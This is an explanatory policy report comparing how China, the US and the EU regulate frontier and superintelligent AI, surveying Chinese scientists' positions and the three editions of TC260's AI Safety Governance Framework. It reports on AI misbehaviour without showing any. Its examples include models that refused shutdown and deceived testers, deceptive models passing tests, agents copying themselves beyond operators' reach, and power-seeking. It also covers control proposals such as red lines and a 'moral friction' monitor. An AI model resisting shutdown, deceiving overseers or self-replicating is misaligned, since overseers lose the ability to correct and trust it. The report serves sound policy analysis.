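# Calls to regulate superintelligent AI in China, compared with proposals in the US and the EU

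## Superintelligence and the bodies that regulate AI in China, the US and the EU

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses humans in essentially all intellectual tasks. No one has built it, and scientists, company heads and politicians disagree about whether governments should let anyone try. In China, this debate has spread from specialists to Communist Party journals and regulators' publications. China, the United States and the European Union all regulate AI already, but their measures range from statutes that carry fines to voluntary frameworks. It is also easy to mistakenly compare a law in one jurisdiction with a proposal in another.

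### The main terms

Most AI is narrow, meaning that it does one kind of task, such as reading X-rays. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), Lu Chuanying contrasts such programs with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a general-purpose system that can learn, reason and adapt across domains. The usual standard for AGI is roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. A system that could do a radiologist's desk work, a hospital's accounts and its legal correspondence about as well as the staff would come close. Superintelligence (超级智能 or 超级人工智能 in Chinese) would outperform the best radiologists, accountants and lawyers, as well as the best AI researchers.

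The US government has recently given the word "superintelligence" a second meaning. The White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (29 September 2026) requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the existing statutory definition of AI, which is broad enough to include software that recommends films. Donald Trump has since announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), though a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking. US official documents about "Super Intelligence" may therefore concern ordinary chatbots. The bill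 described in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) uses the older sense of the word.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. Lawmakers want to define the term in law to identify the small group of models that could cause mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains. This is difficult because the frontier keeps moving. A model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, as with many of Alibaba's Qwen models. Regulators cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, although they can order a company to switch off a chatbot.

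An AI agent plans and carries out multi-step tasks using software tools. An agent asked to fix a faulty program, for example, reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, often without a person approving each step. Agents matter to the debate partly because they can do AI research. An agent that designed its successor's training would be taking part in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

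Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, uses the term only for the point at which AI fully automates AI research and development. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) requires only that AI systems help build new models "with little human involvement". The difference matters to regulators because a rule that applies only at full automation may take effect too late, while one that applies to any AI help would cover the daily work of engineers who use AI to write code.

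Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. An example would be an agent that copied itself onto machines its operators could not reach and kept working after they ordered it to stop. Sun Chenghao, another contributor to the collection by Xiao and colleagues, lists loss of control among the technical risks that China and the US share. Chinese texts also use the phrase more loosely. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes an official passage on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. There the phrase refers to the fear that terrorists will obtain the knowledge, not to people losing control of an AI system.

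### One Chinese word for safety and security

*Anquan* (安全) is the hardest of these terms to translate because it means both safety and security. English-speaking specialists usually use "safety" for harm a system may do through accident or its own behaviour, and "security" for protection against attackers, so translators of Chinese official texts must choose between them. The word is translated as "security" in the Cybersecurity Law (网络安全法) and as "safety" in the AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架), a non-binding statement of risks and countermeasures.

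*Anquan pinggu* (安全评估) is the assessment that a company completes before it registers a public chatbot with the authorities. Some translators write "security assessment" and others "safety assessment". Readers who see only "safety assessment" might expect tests for dangerous capabilities, but much of the work is checking that the chatbot does not produce politically forbidden content. Readers can also make the opposite mistake, because a Chinese passage about "security" can include runaway AI. The harm a passage describes is therefore more informative than how often a document mentions "AI safety".

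### China: the regulators and the rank of their rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's lead AI regulator. It issues binding rules, often jointly with other ministries, and runs the filing system (备案) with which public generative AI services must register. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes technical standards for AI under the CAC's guidance. TC260 released the 2025 edition of the Framework with CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba, Huawei, universities and research laboratories among the edition's contributors.

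| Instrument, strongest first | Issuing body | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (法律) | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; lower rules must conform to it | Cybersecurity Law, with an article on AI since January 2026 |
| Administrative regulation (行政法规) | State Council, the central government's cabinet | Binding | Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025 |
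| Department rule (部门规章) | CAC, alone or with other ministries | Binding, with limited power to create penalties | Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023 |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Binding on technical matters | Standard for labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025 |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | Voluntary, unless a rule makes it compulsory | Basic security requirements for generative AI services, in force since November 2025 |
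| Framework | TC260 and partner bodies | Non-binding | AI Safety Governance Framework, with editions in 2024, 2025 and 2026 |

China has no general AI law. The rules that bind AI companies most directly are department rules, which rank two levels below statutes. Sheehan and Singer judged in late 2025 that controlling politically sensitive content had been the main reason for China's binding AI regulation. Loss of control appeared in the Framework, at the bottom of the table.

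The documents at the bottom of the table matter more than their rank suggests. A recommended standard is formally voluntary, but a company that wants to pass the assessment for filing has a strong reason to follow the standard that describes it. Frameworks also turn into standards quickly. Four months after releasing the first Framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of the labelling standards were in effect by the following autumn. Ten days after the second edition came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework with the voluntary risk guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and expect China to convert its guidance into binding tools much faster. Their forecast is about the system in general, and the passages on loss of control may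 not be among those that become rules.

Party guidance is not part of this legal ranking, but in practice it shapes all of it. A Party Central Committee decision or a speech by Xi Jinping is not a law, and a regulator could not fine a company for breaching one, but ministries treat such texts as instructions about what to regulate next. The CAC is both a state body and a Party body. Under a second name, it is the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission.

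Articles in Party journals are weaker evidence, and their weight depends on who wrote them. *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theoretical journal, publishes Xi's speeches, which state policy, as well as articles by officials and academics. A professor's article in *Qiushi*, or in the Central Party School's newspaper *Study Times*, shows that the editors considered a view acceptable and perhaps useful. Such an article is not binding, and foreign readers who present it as "Beijing's position" overstate its authority.

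### The United States: bills, orders and state laws

As of December 2026, the United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. Pending bills will lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) single out three serious proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

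An executive order directs federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it, as happened to Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. Trump's 2026 order on frontier AI adopts a voluntary standard, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and technology executives signed, is also voluntary. Under it, companies promise internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The White House has since given companies until 31 December to hire the auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. No statute backs the Accord, so it is unclear what penalty a company would face for missing the deadline.

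The binding American rules on frontier developers come from the states:

- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).
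- New York's RAISE Act, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, imposes similar duties. It became law in December 2025 but takes effect only in January 2027, as the lawyer Tam, in *United States*, notes.
- Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, adds yearly independent audits, which begin in 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* points out that these state laws, as written, apply to any developer whose covered models are accessible to users in the state, and so to nearly every major developer in the world. A Chinese company with Californian users could in principle fall under SB 53. Newsom wants to go further, though his measures remain proposals. On 18 November 2026 he put forward emergency shutdown powers and a cap on recursive self-improvement, according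 to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*.

The US federal government has tried repeatedly to override state AI laws through pre-emption, the doctrine that valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces the attempts back to July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a pre-emption statute, writing in its blueprint that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves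 to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). Such a statute would directly threaten California's SB 53. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that treats some state AI laws as already pre-empted.

None of this has displaced the state laws on frontier models. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that neither the president nor an agency can override state law without Congress. Butler is hardly neutral, having opposed every one of these moves, but the administration has no statute to cite. A lawsuit over Colorado's broader AI Act did not settle the matter, because Colorado replaced the Act before any court ruled.

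Congress, meanwhile, has moved away from pre-empting stronger state laws, and none of the three leading bills would now do so. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would originally have barred states from adding requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan outlined a version that would set minimum federal standards and leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, Lau and colleagues report, but Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and may not need his support to pass a bill in the House.

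### The European Union: one regulation and a voluntary code

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in every member state. It sorts uses of AI by risk and prohibits the most harmful. A separate chapter sets duties for general-purpose models and adds further duties for the most capable, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Companies have had to comply with the first prohibitions since February 2025 and with the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine the developers of those models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

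The EU has delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The duties for general-purpose models, the part of the Act most relevant to frontier models, stayed on schedule, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. The amendment also strengthened the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models.

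The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025 that accompanies the Act, shows how developers can meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. A company that declines to sign has the same legal duties and must demonstrate compliance another way. The Code's chapter on the most serious risks is titled "Safety and Security", and Chinese has a single word that covers both terms.

### Where superintelligence fits

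None of SB 53, the RAISE Act, the AI Act or the CAC's rules for generative AI makes superintelligence a legal category. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and untargeted scraping of facial images, but not building a machine that surpasses people. In the American states and the EU, a superintelligent system would come under today's rules mostly because of the amount of computation used to train it. In China, it would come under them because its developer offered it to the public, which leaves open the case of a company that does not release its strongest model. SB 53 and the Code of Practice do not name superintelligence, but both include a model's escape from human control among the risks that developers must consider.

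## Who in China calls for limits on superintelligence, and who disagrees

Chinese scientists publicly disagree about whether to limit the development of superintelligence. At least two prominent scientists have signed a call to prohibit it for now. Others, including a government adviser, would restrict only AI systems with certain dangerous abilities. People on both sides hold official posts, and their demands partly overlap despite their different slogans.

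### Zeng Yi: safety before pace

Zeng Yi is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. On 9 January, People's Daily published his conversation with staff commentator Peng Fei as *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), or "Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence". China Daily published English excerpts in February as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's.

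Zeng thinks AGI and superintelligence differ in kind. He describes AGI as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence and has many uses. Superintelligence would surpass people in every respect, and he expects it to resemble a living being, with its own consciousness and thoughts that people often could not follow. He therefore expects it to be harder to control. He also worries about not knowing whether it would be "super-altruistic" or "super-malevolent".

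Zeng argues that a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe even without malice, because its abilities could magnify a slight difference between its goals and human values. This is the stronger part of his case, because it does not depend on machine consciousness. A chess program can beat the person who wrote it without feeling anything, and a far more capable system could pursue a badly chosen goal in the same way.

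Developers now shape models' behaviour partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Zeng expects this method to fail for superintelligence. A likely reason, given his premises, is that people cannot reliably grade a system whose reasoning they cannot follow, so training would reward answers that merely look good to them. Zeng hopes a superintelligence could develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism rather than obey values imposed from outside. He does not explain how to bring this about. It would also be hard to verify, because people who cannot follow the system's reasoning would struggle to tell empathy from a good imitation.

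Zeng has more confidence in current methods for existing problems such as privacy leaks and disinformation. He says developers can handle these by repeatedly attacking a model, repairing its defences and evaluating it again. But he also says they should not lower safety guardrails out of fear that the guardrails make a model less capable, and he would rather go slower than risk something irreversible.

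He also wants an "efficient and effective" international institution to coordinate AI governance. He argues that a single country might build the first superintelligence, but making it safe for everyone would take cooperation. He would build on the scientific panel and the global dialogue on AI that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025. He assigns more responsibility to countries with advanced AI, which would include China.

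Zeng asks for an order of priorities, but not for a particular statute, licence, limit on training compute or penalty. In the English version, he also does not endorse the proposed prohibition on superintelligence that China Daily's editors mention in their introduction.

Zeng has been blunter elsewhere. In 2023, he told the UN Security Council that it might take decades to give superintelligence practical reasons to protect people, and he signed the open letter asking for a pause in large AI experiments. At an event with the US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said that there was no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, collects his statements and those of Chinese officials in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).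 The institute had a reason to pick the most alarmed remarks, but it gives a source for each.

### The call for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, launched the prohibition statement on 22 October 2025, the date of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the full text, which is one sentence long. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which is "not lifted before there is" both of the following:

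1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That reads the word "prohibition" generously, although the two conditions make the measure temporary in principle. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, whose public must consent, or which authority would stop a developer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thinks these gaps are acceptable because the signatories want to make their shared opposition widely known, which does not require a ready policy.

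The definition is also loose. The introduction published with the *Statement on Superintelligence* refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", but Hardin's press release uses "most cognitive tasks". A regulator using the second version would have to act sooner, because a system could outperform everyone at most tasks and still fail at many others.

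The Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. Yao is a Tsinghua University professor who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Zhang is a former president of Baidu, the Chinese search company, and directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. It is unclear whether Zeng signed. MIRI credits him with two earlier statements on AI risk but not with this one, and his conversation in People's Daily does not show that he signed it. There is also no good evidence that Xue Lan, another Tsinghua scholar prominent in this debate, signed.

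### Red lines drawn in Beijing

Yao and Zhang had worked on more detailed limits before they supported a prohibition. In 2023 they convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Russell and the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The participants met near Oxford, then in Beijing in March 2024, and later in Venice and Shanghai. Yao signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, according to the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* participants' page.

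IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the product of the Beijing meeting, proposes five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, which includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
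- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

The red lines do not depend on a definition of superintelligence. A system that surpassed people only at hacking could cross one, while a superintelligence that stayed within all five would be allowed. Engineers who use AI to write training code would not cross the line on self-improvement, because they still approve the work and take part in it, but an agent that trained its own successor unsupervised would.

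Unlike the prohibition statement, IDAIS also proposes ways to enforce its red lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found their rules adequate. Developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Much of this resembles ordinary product regulation, but the audit would require governments to let outsiders judge their domestic law.

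### Yao, Xue Lan and calls for more safety research

According to MIRI, Yao warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent large models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks. A deceptive model would undermine any rule that relies on testing, because it could behave well only during tests. Shortly before the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023, Yao and other Chinese academics had signed a joint statement asking for mandatory registration and audits of advanced systems, and for immediate shutdown procedures.

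Xue Lan, a public policy scholar and dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, approaches the problem through institutions. At the April 2026 event with Sanders and Zeng, he complained that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. His complaint supports Zeng's wish for an international institution, but it is not a call for a prohibition.

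Several Chinese scientists want more spending on safety instead of a limit on development. In a discussion in ChinaTalk's *Where does China stand in the AI*, the computer scientist Zhang Hongjiang compared AI with nuclear power and asked whether the AI field should not invest 10 or 15 per cent in safety if 95 per cent of nuclear research money goes to it. That is less than half the share IDAIS wants, although Zhang also mentioned human extinction.

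Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes three more:

- Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, and signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. In 2025 he argued that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear. His academy has nevertheless produced little safety research.
- Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the line that equal progress would draw on a graph. His laboratory does some of the best Chinese work on testing for dangerous capabilities.
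- Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, sees a built-in tension between intelligence and control, because an intelligent machine needs some freedom to act. He recommends rigorous evaluation and supervision throughout research, development and use. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

A scientist's signature on an open letter may be a poor guide to what they want later. Huang never withdrew his support for the pause, but his emphasis changed, and most opponents of a pause would accept his later advice.

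### Fudan University's contract with superintelligence

Yang, Chen and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai start from Zeng's view that superintelligence would not be a tool. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, published in June 2026, they argue that ordinary risk management will stop working. Regulators usually identify a hazard, estimate its probability and choose a safeguard, but Yang and colleagues think superintelligence would change the people and relationships involved, so the probabilities would have little meaning. They propose that humans and machines live under a contract that both can revise.

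The lead author had already surveyed technical responses. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, discusses four:

- "Scientist AI", Bengio's proposal for systems that explain the world instead of pursuing goals in it. Yang notes that many consider it too idealistic.
- Superalignment, the attempt to give superintelligence human values. Yang considers its logic sound, except that the weak would have to control the strong.
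- Feeding models synthetic data until their quality collapses, to delay superintelligence. Yang calls this controversial.
- Weakening a superintelligence through data distillation.

Yang adds the principle that a superintelligence should switch itself off when ordered to, and should not copy itself or persuade people to withdraw the order.

The 2026 report turns to ethical responses and gives a procedure. While a system works, software compares how well two models predict each piece of incoming text: the current model and a baseline model. Prediction error is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the text that actually came, so surprising text produces a large error. The software adds up the differences:

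F = Σ (error of current model − error of baseline model)

If F, which the group calls moral friction, exceeds a threshold that people have set, the system stops and alerts a slower program that reasons with explicit logic. This program can label a statement "both true and false", so that a conflict between saving a life and protecting privacy does not make the system fail. If it cannot reconcile the two demands, it sends the case to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public, whose ruling becomes a new rule for the system. The group proposes six months of preparation, pilots until month 18 and worldwide expansion by the end of the third year. It aims to catch more than 90 per cent of moral conflicts.

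The formula is the weak point because it measures surprise, not wrongdoing. A superintelligence that understood a situation perfectly and intended harm would register no friction, while a harmless but unusual request could trigger an alarm. The group also takes its first reference examples from datasets of human preferences, the kind of data used in the training that Zeng expects to fail.

The group places an "Ethicist AI" above this procedure, an arbiter that would convene people and machines to renegotiate the contract. At each revision, a superintelligence's vote would count as much as one person's. The group argues that a contract with unequal votes is just a command, which humans would be too weak to enforce. But a system that can copy itself could multiply its votes, so the proposal would need something like the first Beijing red line to work. The group admits in its conclusion that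 a superintelligence might reinterpret every line of the contract.

### Gao Wen and Gong Ke: restrict the dangerous systems only

The most direct replies to calls for restraint came on 2 December 2026, at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong, two days after the heads of the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI published essays in favour of slower development. The South China Morning Post reported the discussion on 3 December. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* and Faisal's (2026) *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* retell that report, so their matching quotations are not independent confirmation.

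Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He rejected restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another", and wanted regulators to focus on making systems trustworthy. But he would allow restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

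Gong Ke, who runs a research institute on China's AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and called AI an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He also wants mandatory incident reporting and proposed that China and the US agree on which accidents developers must report.

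This position deserves to be taken seriously, partly because most uses of AI have little to do with superintelligence and a general slowdown would delay them too. In January Gong explained that China's "AI Plus" plan emphasises spreading and adopting AI rather than building AGI, according to Digital Watch's *China’s AI+ Economy* (2026). The plan aims for AI agents to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Gong's suspicion of company heads also has some basis, since a leading firm may gain from a rule that stops others from catching up. China itself has little incentive to stop, because it has nearly caught up with the US. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford University figures in Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026).

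China's emphasis on adopting AI can also be used to argue for limits. If China's plan does not depend on AGI, a narrow prohibition on superintelligence would set China back less than a slowdown of all frontier work. Gao and Gong were answering calls for a slowdown, and their objections apply less clearly to the proposed prohibition that Yao and Zhang signed.

Regulating AI like civil aviation would be more demanding than Gong's remarks suggest. Regulators certify an aircraft design before it carries passengers, and they can ground a whole fleet after a crash. Similar rules for AI would require approval before release and let regulators withdraw a model, a power that open-weight models would largely escape. Aviation safety also improved because investigators could study crashes and airlines could then change their practices, whereas Zeng fears an AI accident that would leave no opportunity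 to learn from it.

### Where the two sides meet

Gao's exception covers systems that can rewrite their goals or escape their design limits, which makes it broader than his slogan suggests. Such systems are close to what Zeng and Yao fear, and IDAIS would also restrict unsupervised self-improvement. The proposals differ mainly in when a limit would apply and who would have to prove what.

| | Prohibition statement, 2025 | Beijing red lines, 2024 | Gao Wen, 2026 |
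|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Development of superintelligence | Five dangerous abilities or kinds of conduct | Systems that can exceed their design or change their goals |
| When limits apply | Before anyone builds it | From registration of large training runs onwards | Not specified |
| Burden of proof | On those who want to build it | On developers | Not specified |
| When limits end | After scientific consensus and public support | No end date | Not specified |

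The blank answers in the last column matter because "exceeding its original design" has no clear meaning unless someone fixes the limits beforehand. Developers train a modern model and then test what it can do, rather than writing its abilities into a design. If regulators had to look for such abilities before release, Gao's exception could cover every frontier model, but if they acted only after a model had changed its goals, they might be too late.

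Xue Lan, who moderated the discussion, raised this problem himself, warning that even the developers of the most capable models might fail to foresee a breach of the limits they had imposed, The Free Press Journal reports. According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, Xue also said that recursive self-improvement had already begun, but gave priority to how models behave over slowing their development. He therefore shares much of Zeng's diagnosis and some of Gao's reluctance. If Xue is right about what developers can foresee, Gao's policy requires testing during development as well as before release, and regulators need access to unreleased models.

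### Evidence that either side influences policy

Both sides have access to officials, though this doesn't show that officials follow their advice. Gao sits on the national advisory committee. Yao, Xue and Zeng help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which MIRI describes as China's own AI safety institute. The Fudan group has an adviser from the China Electronics Standardization Institute, through whom its ideas could reach technical standards.

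A staff commentator at People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng, and its editors were willing to print that safety should come before speed. Logogram argues that Chinese experts avoid contradicting settled Party positions but can speak fairly freely when the leadership has not decided. If so, the public disagreement between Zeng and Gao suggests that the question of pace was still open, at least for experts. Logogram also doubts that such warnings are mainly a performance for foreigners, because scientists often give them in Chinese to Chinese audiences.

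Official language has since moved closer to the scientists' concerns. In July 2026, six months after Zeng's conversation appeared, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must remain "always under human control". He called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as The Standard's *China's Xi says AI should not be dominated by one country* (2026) reports. Scientists and diplomats were making similar arguments years before People's Daily printed Zeng's conversation, so it should not be credited with Xi's wording. In July 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", in a passage that MIRI quotes. Zeng briefed the Council that same month.

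Xi's four measures are also consistent with Gao and Gong's position. Monitoring and emergency response are compatible with rapid development, and none of the four requires a company to wait before training a stronger model.

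## What Chinese official documents say about losing control of AI

In 2024, Chinese official texts treated loss of control over AI as a future possibility. By September 2026, they reported that some models had refused to shut down and had deceived the people testing them. The three editions of TC260's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework give the fullest account. Xi Jinping and writers in the Party journal *Qiushi* have more political authority but have discussed the subject in much less detail. None of them has asked developers to slow down.

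Chinese officials have no agreed definition of loss of control. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found none in the Chinese literature on AI. It started instead from the everyday meaning of *shikong* (loss of control), which also covers ordinary malfunctions. A delivery robot that drives into a wall is out of control in that sense, even though its owner can still pick it up and switch it off.

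### Three editions of one warning

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) mentions "loss of control" in a passage about AI in finance, energy and traffic, where it means a breakdown caused by misuse or attack. The last risk on the framework's list, described in one sentence, is that AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try "to seize control from humans". It comes under ethics, after discrimination and changing attitudes to employment and fertility. The Chinese wording is more cautious than this official English version. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the Chinese text says only that such a future could not be ruled out.

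Testers can check for some of the items in that sentence, such as a model renting a server without permission or copying its parameters to another machine, but there is no accepted test for self-awareness. A system could do everything else on the list without being self-aware.

The second edition, released on 15 September 2025, added a trigger for loss of control. In the passage that Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) quotes in English, AI makes "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", then acquires resources, copies itself and competes with people for control. Such leaps would make regulation harder, because regulators can step in when they see a model gradually approaching a dangerous level, but a sudden leap would make even recent test results out of date.

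TC260 also gave the subject more prominence in the 2025 edition of its framework by adding a governing principle of trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival. Sheehan and Singer quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who considered the attention to existential risk one of the edition's most important changes. The 2025 text also proposed remedies, including circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first edition to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual.

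TC260 released the third edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's National Cybersecurity Week. The CAC's data and technology centre was among the drafters, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework's preface says that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that it already shows a self-accelerating tendency, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. The preface leaves open whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed what people can foresee and control, but says the question needs attention and vigilance.

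| | 1.0, September 2024 | 2.0, September 2025 | 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the danger | Fast development of AI | A sudden leap in intelligence | Models that improve themselves |
| When | In the future | In the future | Self-improvement has begun; loss of control is an open question |
| Main fear | AI gains resources, copies itself and tries to seize control | The same sequence, after the leap | Progress outruns human foresight and control |
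| Governing principle on loss of control | None | Yes | Yes, with agents named as a prominent risk |

The preface gives no evidence for its claim about self-improvement and does not define the term. The claim is true if self-improvement means engineers using AI to write the next model's code, but overstated if the term means fully automated research. A regulator could not tell from the preface which projects deserve vigilance.

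Some Chinese companies are openly pursuing the stronger version. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Beijing developer Z.AI, told employees in July that the company would spend two years working towards AI that can improve itself, Mint reports. Tang also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how models reach decisions. The preface does not require Z.AI to change either plan.

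The 2026 edition includes an English version, starting on page 49. Mint's *AI race* quotes the phrase "self-accelerating trend" from it and takes the English version as a sign that China wanted to reach Western readers. That may be partly true, but TC260 had also published the first two editions in English. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the 2025 edition was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, partly because TC260 released it during the domestic Cybersecurity Week rather than at the UN meetings a week later. TC260 released the 2026 edition during Cybersecurity Week too.

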